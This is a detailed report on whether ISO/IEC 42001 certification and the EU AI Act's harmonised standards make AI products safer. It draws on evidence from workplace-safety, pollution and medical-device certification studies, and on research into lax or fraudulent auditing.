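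The brief's main objection is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. It cites Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, for this point. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications might worry about bad loans and lawsuits, whereas the Act addresses the harm to an applicant whom the system wrongly turns down.

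The brief also finds that international work often focuses on the organisation, while the Act needs requirements for the product. Some documents contain only guidance, which cannot support a presumption of conformity, and existing standards do not cover many modern systems, such as those based on generative AI. The JRC describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act, but thinks a European standard could reuse some of its clauses.

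The objection about whose risks count is a little weaker against ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard includes an impact assessment, but a company can still document a severe impact on loan applicants and accept it.

The JRC accepts that standards can't prescribe safeguards, accuracy measures and thresholds for every AI product, in the way that a helmet standard prescribes a drop test. Providers would still choose many of them, but the JRC wants standards to make providers demonstrate that their choices are appropriate and that their safeguards work. On this view, a company can keep much of the flexibility that supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 value, provided that the law sets the aim and the company must prove that its product achieves it.

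Pouget and Zuhdi think the standards may need to be more precise than that for assessors to verify compliance objectively. They cite another JRC study, which rated eight promising AI standards as middling or poor for maturity and detail. They also acknowledge that it is hard to write better standards when AI covers so many techniques and uses.

### How the European standard ties a quality system to each product

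CEN and CENELEC drafted a new quality-management standard for the Act, *prEN 18286* (2025), and circulated it for comment. The draft borrows several passages from ISO/IEC 42001 but defines quality as meeting legal requirements. For each AI system, the provider must translate those requirements into specific features that its engineers can build and check. The table compares the draft, which may differ from the final text, with ISO/IEC 42001.

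| Point | ISO/IEC 42001 | Draft prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Objectives that the organisation chooses | Legal compliance that protects health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Requirements | Mainly for the organisation's processes | Complete, unambiguous and checkable requirements for each AI system |
| Tests | Documented measures, with criteria for their use | Methods with numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results |
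| Departures from the reference text | Reasons for leaving out a control | Evidence that the product still meets every essential requirement |
| Effectiveness | The organisation did what it planned and got the planned results | The quality system and the AI systems themselves meet the applicable requirements |
| Failure to conform | Correct it and consider the cause | Also inform the relevant authorities and customers, including about any withdrawal or recall |

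Under ISO/IEC 42001, the maker of the skin-cancer tool could use the F1 score to approve the version that misses 40 per cent of cancers. The draft contains no accuracy figure either, so the maker could try to do the same under it. But the maker would have to connect the pass mark to the Act's requirement for appropriate accuracy and to the risks it had identified, and complete the validation before selling the tool. An authority that thought the tool missed too many cancers despite its score could challenge the tool itself as well as the company's procedures.

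The draft also narrows the definition of a requirement to stated expectations, so an auditor can no longer use the definition to argue that custom has made a particular test obligatory. However, the draft requires test plans to be "aligned with best practices", which gives the auditor a firmer basis for the same objection.

Someone still has to set the numerical limits. The draft refers providers to other planned standards on risk management, accuracy and robustness, data quality, cybersecurity, and the evaluation of systems that process language or images. These may narrow the provider's choices, but some limits involve political judgements. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, the people writing European standards feel they have neither the expertise nor the authority to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights. Consumer and digital-rights groups agree that such decisions belong in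 the democratic process.

Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the Commission could set some of these limits itself. For example, it could require further investigation whenever a tool for evaluating workers gave protected groups scores that consistently differed by 20 per cent, and set a much lower threshold for access to medical care. Hiring software would then be treated more like diagnostic tests, where the threshold comes from outside the manufacturer.

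### Where the standards and deadlines stand

CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to the technology-regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published to support the Act, with others to follow, such as those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The standard's citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

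Companies do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The main start date was 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed it because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For machinery, the EU will instead add matching requirements to the machinery law by August 2028.

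Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil-society organisation, complained that the process for developing these standards lacked transparency and inclusiveness, according to the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint matters for safety as well as for good administration, because standards writers can decide in private much of what a vague legal phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" means in practice.

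### Legal presumption and actual safety

The European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026 gave the international text the status of a European standard, which national standards bodies then publish as their own. It did not give companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that requires a citation in the Official Journal. Seven months later, EN 18286 became the first standard to be cited there for the Act.

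A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 has done some of the work required by the draft of EN 18286. The draft matches most of its main clauses, including those on leadership, planning and resources, to clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. It lists no counterpart for its strategy for legal compliance or for its clause on operation and control, which covers changes to a system, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The company would have to add these and show that each high-risk product complies with the law.

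Even EN 18286 gives only a limited presumption of conformity. In the draft, the presumption covers the Act's requirements for a quality system and monitoring after sale, and the basic duty to have technical documentation. It covers risk management only if the provider's risk system also complies with the Act's separate article on that subject. A company could follow the standard fully and still have to prove that its hiring software was accurate, that its data were suitable and that people could oversee the software.

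None of this shows how much ISO/IEC 42001 improves safety, because the JRC compared the aims and wording of standards with those of the Act, without comparing the products of companies that do and don't use ISO/IEC 42001. A careful company could use the standard to build a very safe product and still have to demonstrate compliance by another route. A product could also be legally presumed to comply and still be dangerous, because the tests its provider chose missed something important.

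Regulators' practice is somewhat better evidence about safety, since people with long experience of dangerous products have kept product requirements alongside management systems. This counts against relying on a certificate alone, especially where the manufacturer would otherwise set its own limits. But regulators may also keep a rule out of habit or fear of blame, so their practice cannot establish how many injuries product requirements and management systems each prevent. The AI Act cannot yet help answer that question for high-risk systems, because no provider has to meet its requirements for them before December 2027.

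## Measured effects of certification in other industries

ISO/IEC 42001 was published in December 2023, too recently for the kind of long-run accident studies that researchers have done on older standards. The closest match among those older standards is OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that a group of certifying bodies published in 1999 and ISO 45001 later replaced. It required a company to identify hazards, assess the risks, choose controls and check that they worked. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it didn't set the results a company had to achieve, so a factory with a high injury rate could still hold a certificate.

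### Separating safer workplaces from the effect of the standard

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries for two reasons. Safer workplaces may be more likely to seek certificates (a selection effect), or adopting the standard may itself prevent injuries (a treatment effect). In either case, a buyer can use the certificate to choose the safer supplier. A company deciding whether to adopt the standard, or a government deciding whether to require it, needs to know the treatment effect.

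Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, estimated both effects for US workplaces by combining certification records with the injury figures that workplaces reported to the Bureau of Labor Statistics between 1995 and 2016. LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview with Martin Cottam, chair of ISO's committee on workplace safety, gives more detail on the data. Ten certification bodies supplied the records, which covered just over 1,300 certifications. The injury survey goes to nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and the law requires private employers that receive it to respond.

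Safer workplaces were more likely to adopt OHSAS 18001. In the working-paper version that Cottam describes, each additional case of injury or illness was associated with 21 per cent lower odds of a workplace adopting the standard within two years. For each additional case that caused lost working time, the odds were 36 per cent lower.

To measure the standard's effect on injuries, the researchers had to estimate how many injuries the certified workplaces would have had without it. They used each workplace's characteristics to estimate how likely it was to seek a certificate, then paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that was about equally likely to seek one. This is called propensity score matching. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

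For example, a certified factory and a matched uncertified one might each start with 50 injuries a year. If the uncertified factory later has 45, the certified one would probably also have had about 45 without the standard. If the certified factory actually has 36, the estimated effect of the standard is a 20 per cent fall, from 45 to 36. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 28 per cent fall, from 50 to 36, to the standard.

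Viswanathan and colleagues' estimate for injuries and illnesses as a whole was also 20 per cent. For cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties, it was 24 per cent.

This is probably the best evidence that a standard with no performance limits can make people safer. It is not conclusive, although BSI, which sells certification, says it is in *Prioritizing people* (2022). By BSI's account, the analysis covered about 300 certified workplaces, far fewer than the 1,300 certifications in the records. Matching also accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. A factory that hires a determined safety manager may both apply for a certificate and have fewer injuries, and the manager's work may explain most of the difference in injuries.

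The injury figures are incomplete too. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, David Michaels, a former head of the federal workplace-safety agency, cited the Bureau's own estimate that its survey picks up between 40 and 70 per cent of workplace injuries. If every workplace missed the same share, the undercount would not affect the 20 per cent figure. But certification can change what people record. A newly certified factory might log cuts and sprains it used to ignore, which would hide some of the benefit. It might also discourage workers from reporting injuries, which would exaggerate the benefit.

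Cottam also mentions that the estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise and that the study does not explain what the certified workplaces did differently. The missing explanation matters for the claim that following a standard leads people to the measures experts would recommend. A fall in injuries suggests that the workplaces adopted some useful measures, but they could have missed many others.

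### Workplace studies that found little or no effect

In Denmark, researchers found a similar gap between certified and uncertified workplaces, but no sign that certification widened it. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems between 2010 and 2018 with 12,297 similar ones that did not. The adopters' rate of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower at the three-year follow-up. Their rate of all reportable accidents did not improve relative to the other workplaces either.

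Dyreborg and colleagues think the early gap could come from selection or from improvements workplaces made while preparing for the audit. If preparation explains the gap, the standard may have prevented accidents before certification. But preparation usually takes 6 to 18 months, according to research cited by Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, so a gap two years before certification is more likely to reflect selection.

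If certification had cut severe accidents in Denmark by 20 per cent, the adopters' rate would have fallen from 14 per cent below that of other workplaces to about 31 per cent below. The margin of error at follow-up runs from 3 to 25 per cent below, so an effect as large as the American one seems unlikely, though the starting figure is also uncertain. Uncertified Danish workplaces may already have done much of what OHSAS 18001 requires, in which case a certificate would have added little.

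A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms can be misleading, as a study of Spanish firms shows. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 firms, of which 1,898 were certified. The certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62, but the difference was not statistically significant. The certified firms had more than 12 times as many deaths per employee, which was a significant difference.

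The result does not show that certificates cause deaths. Certification was more common in industries with more accidents, possibly because firms in those industries are under more pressure to look safe. The survey also asked about a single two-year period, so the researchers could not compare each firm with its own past. The result does mean that buyers can't assume certificates always go to the safest companies, since which companies get certified depends on which have a reason to want a certificate.

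The earlier studies that Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues review also had mixed results. Accidents fell after certification in a study of 149 Spanish firms and another of 37 Croatian companies, but not at four Colombian petrochemical companies.

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational injury* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) followed three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in Iran from 1999 to 2009. At one certified company, average annual injuries per 100 employees fell from 15.9 before certification to 4.9 afterwards. At the other two certified companies, the rate barely changed, going from 4.1 to 3.8 and from 3.1 to 3.2. Across all six companies, the researchers found no significant effect of certification.

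Even the one success is less clear in the yearly figures, because that company's injury rate had already dropped from 20.3 in 1999 to 15.9 in 2001, the year before it was certified. Ghahramani and Summala also suggest that departments may have deliberately left some injuries unrecorded, especially after certification. Six companies are too few to rule out an average benefit of 20 per cent, but the other two certified companies showed no improvement.

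### Safety violations at 211 manufacturers

Lo and colleagues looked at breaches of safety law instead of injuries. They searched for OHSAS 18001 certificates among 8,477 listed American manufacturers and analysed the 211 firms for which they had a certification date and financial records. To predict how each firm would have done without a certificate, they took its own figure from two years before certification and added the change at similar uncertified firms over the same period:

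effect = actual figure − (starting figure + change at similar firms)

By the year of certification, the firms had significantly fewer violations per employee than the method predicted. Their productivity and profitability also rose by more than predicted. Sales growth improved only after certification, when the firms could show customers their certificates.

Productivity rose before the firms had a certificate to advertise, which gives some reason to doubt that certification is only for show. Lo and colleagues also checked the year before the firms probably started work on the standard and found no sign that they were already improving.

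The result on violations is harder to interpret. The researchers matched firms on industry, size and profitability but not on safety, because they lacked the resources to collect violation records for every listed firm. The matched groups had similar violation rates at the start, but these were so low that there was little to improve. The certified firms began with 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, or about one a year for every 112,000 workers. Fewer violations may also reflect fewer inspections, because a firm that isn't inspected has no recorded violations. The figures also covered whole firms from the date of their first certificate, even if most of their factories didn't have one.

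### What an outside audit adds

A company that gets an OHSAS 18001 certificate usually adopts the management system and submits to outside audits at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. The American chemical industry introduced them years apart. Its trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India damaged public trust in chemical companies. Members had to follow its management codes from the beginning, but the association did not require certification by independent auditors until 2005.

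*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) compared accidents at members' plants with accidents at similar plants owned by non-members, before and after that change. Using records for 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, it found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents overall or on fatal accidents.

Selection bias is less of a problem here than in the OHSAS studies, because a member could avoid the audits only by leaving the association. But the members may have already made the easier improvements, since earlier research found that joining Responsible Care reduced accidents between 1988 and 2001.

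Li and colleagues suggest that a chemical plant has its own reasons to prevent accidents and would follow the safety rules even without an auditor. They contrast this with pollution, which mostly harms other people. According to research they cite, members' pollution rose relative to other plants' in the programme's early years and fell by more than other plants' once certification began.

If this explanation is right, outside audits could be especially useful for AI, because many of the people an AI product can harm have no connection with the company that made it. But the explanation is tentative, because the researchers offered it to make sense of their result and did not test it directly.

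### FDA inspections of medical-device factories

The study closest to product safety is *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015). ISO 9000 is the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. The study examined factories that make medical devices, where a production mistake can injure a patient. It measured performance using inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so it did not have to rely on what the factories or their certifiers said.

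Gray and colleagues matched certified factories with similar uncertified ones and followed them over time. Factories certified while the standard was still spreading tended to comply significantly better with required processes than their matches did. Factories certified later had a smaller advantage over their matches. Compliance also worsened in the years after certification.

These findings help explain why other studies of ISO 9000 disagree. A study of early adopters soon after certification could easily find a benefit, while a study of late adopters several years after certification might find none. The findings also mean that an average effect can overstate what a new certificate would achieve today.

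Early adopters may have had better motives. A company that gets certified when few competitors are may want a better factory, whereas a later applicant may only want to keep a customer who requires the certificate. Early adopters may also have had better factories to begin with, in ways the matching did not capture. The decline after certification is harder to explain by selection, because the factories had already chosen to certify. It happened even though certified companies normally face regular surveillance audits.

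A well-run factory can follow the required processes and still make a pump with a dangerous design flaw. All the factories also had to obey FDA rules, so the study measured what a voluntary standard added to binding law. An AI company that faces no comparable law might gain more from a standard because it starts with fewer safeguards. It might also gain less because no government inspector would check its work.

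### Planning laws and toxic releases

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted management-based regulations that required factories to plan how to reduce the risks from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, studied their effects using data on just over 31,000 factories across the country. Factories subject to a planning law reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other factories did. They were also more likely to take steps to produce less toxic waste.

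The effect is encouraging because much of the harm from toxic releases falls on people outside the factory. Selection is also less of a concern than with voluntary certificates, since a factory could not opt in or out without moving to another state. But the states that passed the laws may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced other environmental rules.

A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, supports the finding. It examined similar state programmes and a 1990 federal pollution-prevention law, and found strong evidence that such policies can affect how much factories pollute.

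Both studies rely on figures that factories report themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* warns that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify them. A factory that expects a check may report releases it would otherwise have left out, so its reported pollution could rise even as its real pollution fell. Total weight is also a crude measure of harm, because a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of something lethal.

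Food safety would be a closer comparison with AI products because the people at risk are the customers. But the US Department of Agriculture's review of 47 meat and poultry plants assessed their plans and procedures and did not measure how many people their meat made ill.

### How far the results carry over to AI

When a worker gets hurt, the employer pays for much of the harm. Lo and colleagues list medical treatment, insurance premiums, overtime and training replacements among the costs. The employer therefore often has a financial reason to fix a dangerous machine. But a chatbot's developer may bear little of the cost when the chatbot gives a teenager harmful advice, so ISO/IEC 42001 alone would probably reduce this kind of harm less than the OHSAS results suggest.

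The pollution studies are a better guide to harm to outsiders, but the factories in them faced pressures that an AI company may not. The law required the planning, and American factories also had to report their releases to a public inventory, where neighbours and journalists could look them up. A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 voluntarily and keeps its risk assessments private has less to fear if it does nothing.

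How well the workplace studies apply to AI products also depends on whether anyone can count the harm. A clinic that uses the skin-cancer tool will eventually learn about many of the melanomas it missed, and a shop can count the wrong refunds its customer-service bot has paid. For frequent, countable harms like these, the studies are a reasonable guide. They suggest a modest average benefit, perhaps less than 20 per cent, with large differences between companies. The studies are a poorer guide when the person harmed can't tell what happened, like a job applicant who never learns that faulty software rejected them. The company then doesn't learn that its controls have failed, and researchers can't measure the harm.

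Rare disasters are even harder to study. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) addresses this difficulty for chemical plants, where the most severe accidents are unlikely. There are also far fewer AI companies to compare.

Suppose that each uncertified AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that certification reduces this chance by 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that reduction with a standard statistical test, a study of 50 certified and 50 uncertified companies would have to last about 7,000 years, during which the uncertified companies would cause about 350 disasters.

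The evidence for a benefit is weakest for the most serious accidents. The American estimate was imprecise for the most severe injuries, the rate of severe accidents in Denmark did not fall further after certification, and the audits of chemical plants had no detectable effect on fatal accidents. Researchers can study smaller failures, which are more common, but a system that prevents sprained ankles won't necessarily prevent explosions. Aviation has a similar problem because crashes are rare. In *SMS Under the Microscope*, Darby (2013) reported on a systematic review of safety management systems and asked whether the idea had been oversold.

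One result might favour AI companies, which spend heavily on research. Lo and colleagues found a larger safety benefit at firms that spent more on research and development relative to their size. But they used this spending as a sign of complicated production, in which workers face unfamiliar hazards, and did not study whether a standard helps a firm find dangers in the product it is inventing.

*Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001* (Lafuente and Abad, 2018) suggests that a safety management system may be incompatible with the kind of knowledge a workplace depends on. A factory can write down how to fit a guard to a saw, but much of the skill of finding a new AI model's weaknesses probably comes from practice, and a written procedure may capture it badly.

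The decline that Gray and colleagues found could also be a bigger problem for AI. A factory that makes the same pump for years can still benefit from its old procedures, even if staff follow them less carefully. An AI company may replace its main model several times before its certificate expires, which can make its tests outdated no matter how well staff run them.

Better evidence would come from a rule that assigned a standard to some companies but not to nearly identical ones. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) used a similar rule to study government inspections. The federal agency targeted workplaces whose injury rate was above a cutoff. Workplaces just above the cutoff should differ little from those just below it, so a later difference in their injuries is likely to come from the inspections.

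No such line determines which AI companies adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The EU AI Act will require providers to have a quality-management system for high-risk uses but not for many others. The Act's product requirements for high-risk systems will start at the same time, so if those systems became safer than similar systems outside the category, researchers would struggle to tell whether the management systems or the product requirements were the cause.

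## Studies of superficial compliance and weak auditing

The studies of injuries and pollution average together companies that took their management systems seriously and companies that may have done little more than write the documents. Superficial compliance, which scholars call decoupling, means having the documents a standard requires without changing daily practice. If it is common and outsiders can't detect it, a certificate is weak evidence that a company applied ISO/IEC 42001 rigorously. Most of the research on decoupling concerns ISO 9001, which companies have used for decades.

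### Managers who follow only part of the standard

Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, compared 21 Bulgarian organisations that held ISO 9001 certificates. They found that, despite certification, managers deliberately disregarded some of the requirements their organisations had formally adopted, particularly those on top management's commitment and on documents.

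Skipping some requirements may be harmless. The owner of a small workshop who inspects every part may not need a written procedure, and Georgiev and Georgiev urge ISO to consider making its standards more flexible. But skipping the requirements on top management could do damage under ISO/IEC 42001, because the managers who accept the residual risk might sign without reading.

The study covers too few organisations, all in one country, to establish how common the practice is, but it shows that a certifier can miss or tolerate it.

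### Fake certificates in China

*Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) reports more serious abuses, drawing on 40 interviews with quality managers, consultants and auditors who had worked in China or with Chinese suppliers. China then held close to 300,000 of the world's 1.5 million ISO 9001 certificates. The table lists the kinds of fake certificate the paper identifies, with a check that might expose each.

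| Kind of certificate | How the company gets it | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Someone alters a copy of a real certificate | Asking the named certifier |
| Unaccredited | A certifier without accreditation sells it | Looking up the certifier's accreditation |
| Paperwork only | An accredited certifier accepts a basic, often copied, set of documents | Comparing the documents with the factory's work |
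| Implemented but unused | A consultant writes a full system, and staff produce false records for each audit | Unannounced visits and talking to staff |

Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral think paperwork-only compliance is probably the most common kind. Nearly 90 per cent of the interviewees mentioned lax audits, and about 70 per cent said auditors might renew a certificate without visiting the company. In some cases the same firm set up the quality system and then audited it. One interviewee had been offered a certificate for about 6,000 euros.

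The unused system is the hardest for an outsider to recognise. In the chatbot example, the minimal team did the little it wrote down. But a dishonest company could write up the rigorous team's tests without running them, and an auditor who read only the file would have trouble telling that the tests were never run.

Nobody knows how common any of this is. One interviewee, who audited suppliers for American clients, estimated that half of the certificates were fake, and another estimated that 75 per cent broke the international accreditation rules. The researchers found their interviewees partly through referrals, so they may have reached people with similar complaints. By contrast, in a survey by the UN's industrial development agency, 75 per cent of nearly 7,000 company representatives rated the credibility of certifiers in China as good or very good. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral discount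 that result because China's accreditation body promoted the survey and companies may have given the answers they thought it wanted.

In the same survey, 7 per cent of the organisations said they had set up ISO 9001 and been certified in under three months. This usually takes 12 to 18 months. A company certified that quickly may already have had a good system, so the speed doesn't prove fraud, but a buyer can reasonably ask how the company managed it.

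Several interviewees had seen similar fraud in Europe and North America, so the problem is not unique to China. Some buyers had stopped relying on certificates and audited every supplier themselves.

### Why an auditor may be lenient

A company that wants a certificate chooses the certifier and pays it. If the certifier refuses, it may lose the fees for the yearly surveillance audits and the renewal, and the company can try a competitor. A certifier that cares only about money will be lenient when

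F > p × L

Here F is the future fees from the client, p is the chance that someone discovers the lenient audit, and L is what discovery would cost the certifier. If a client is worth 60,000 in future fees and discovery would cost 3 million in lost business, leniency is profitable when p is below 2 per cent. It could easily be that low, because nobody normally repeats the audit.

Many auditors care about doing the job properly, but even they may become biased. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite psychological research suggesting that people can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies being rated. The ratings differed more when the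 agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and colleagues then tested whether changing these incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The formal rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for filing a false report.

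Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

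- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report found.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

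The researchers also arranged secret re-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, and many of their figures fell suspiciously just below it. The new system reduced such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

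Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the old system's auditors simply lacked skill. Gujarat's rules on qualifications and rotation were not enough to keep them honest.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they couldn't establish how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. A pollution auditor measures a quantity and compares it with a legal limit, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly judges whether a process meets general requirements. But the conflict of interest is much the same. Duflo and colleagues name certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, as another market in which the audited company picks and pays the auditor.

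### The PIP breast implants

Even an honest auditor can miss a dangerous product if the audit covers only the manufacturer's system. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants for almost two decades. European law required a notified body to assess the company, so PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system and design file.

French regulators inspected PIP's premises in March 2010 after safety reports about its implants rose and the company gave inconsistent answers. They found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in its approved specification, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). Estimates of how many women had received the implants range from about 300,000 in 65 countries (DW, *European court rules women have little chance of compensation*, 2017) to more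 than 400,000 in 68 countries (FDAnews, *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*).

According to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and systematically hid all evidence of the other material. The certifier maintains that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products".

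In lawsuits over breast implants, French courts disagreed about whether the certifier TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A commercial court ordered it to pay compensation in 2013. An appeal court overturned that decision in 2015, finding that the certifier had no duty to take samples or start tests on implants already on the market. France's highest court threw out the appeal ruling in 2018, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal dismissed the claims of many of the plaintiffs, according to the certifier's own statement, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021).

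The certificate didn't protect the hundreds of thousands of women who received the implants, even though the manufacturer was subject to binding product law as well as a quality system. Either the auditors did everything the rules required, as the 2015 court found, or a negligent audit went unnoticed for years.

An AI company could deceive its auditors in a similar way by showing them test results from one version of a model and releasing another. Reading the records would not reveal this, but repeating some of the tests on the released version probably would. The PIP case shows why an auditor may need to examine the product as well as the paperwork, but it was an extreme case of fraud and is not evidence of how often system audits fail.

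### Who can audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets extra rules for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB includes ISO/IEC 42006 in its accreditation requirements for these certifiers. The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, quotes many of the standard's clauses alongside the general rules for certifiers.

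Each auditor needs a university-level education, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least a year of work related to AI systems. They must also complete 24 hours of training and gain experience of auditing management systems. Together, the team must understand machine learning, risk and impact assessment, and the technical areas the certificate covers. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed.

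These requirements are sensible, but an auditor could meet the experience rules without ever having tested a language model. Experience with ISO/IEC 42001 is also scarce. A lead auditor is supposed to have taken part in three audits to that standard, but during a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, three information-security audits are accepted instead.

The rules deal with one of the abuses that interviewees described in China. A certifier may not advise a client on its AI management system or carry out the client's internal audits. It must also show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, and it can object to individual auditors, whom the certifier must replace if the objection is valid.

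A drawback of the ban on advice is that auditors may not recommend specific solutions for the client's AI systems, even when they know of one. If an auditor of the chatbot for teenagers knew that testing whole conversations reveals failures that don't show up when testing single messages, they could question whether the company's tests were valid but couldn't recommend the better test.

### How certifiers set the length of an audit

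The calculation of audit time starts with the number of people who work on the AI systems and the company's role. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, gives the base figures. A company with up to ten people working on AI systems needs 5 auditor days if it produces the systems and 3.5 if it only uses them. A company with 46 to 65 such people and several roles needs 13 auditor days, or about a week and a half for two auditors.

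The certifier then adjusts the number of days. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, considers regulated sectors, complex AI systems, sensitive or high-risk uses and reliance on other companies. Under the rules that NABCB quotes, a certifier can divide the days among its auditors but cannot reduce the calculated total. If certifiers follow this rule, it limits price-cutting of the kind seen in Gujarat.

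Headcount is a reasonable guide to how many processes and records an audit must check, but a poor guide to how much harm a product could do. A company of 50 people would have the same base figure whether it had a thousand users or fifty million. The adjustments may partly correct for this, but 13 days would still leave an audit team little time for technical tests after reading documents and interviewing staff.

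### Whether auditors must test the model

An audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system and check whether the company is ready. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a visit before stage 2 that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management. In stage 2, the auditors check that the system works and that the company follows "its own policies, objectives and procedures".

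Auditors must gather evidence through at least interviews, observation and a review of documents and records. They may use other methods, but the rules on evidence and audit objectives don't require them to run their own tests on a model. An auditor who never uses a company's chatbot can therefore still confirm that the company tested it.

A company can also ask to keep its source code, raw data or records confidential. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, it must tell the company that the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access. This requirement is a safeguard, but it depends on the judgement of a certifier that could lose the client by insisting on access.

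A determined auditor could cite ISO/IEC 42006 when objecting that a word filter is not enough to protect teenagers in a crisis. Under the standard, one objective of the audit is to ensure that the company, "based on the risk assessment, has identified the necessary controls". However, the rules require auditors to name a specific requirement and the evidence for the breach in every finding of nonconformity, so lenient risk criteria would still be hard to challenge.

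### What a certificate attests

A certificate attests that an outside body examined a sample of evidence and found that a company's management system, within a stated scope, met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001. It must identify which version of the company's list of controls, called the statement of applicability, the auditors used. It must also state that it does not authorise the company to label its products, processes or services. To put a mark on the AI product itself, a company needs a separate product certification.

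For example, the *ISO 42001 FAQs* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, state that AWS's certificate covers its AI management process for a listed set of services, and that customers don't become certified by using those services.

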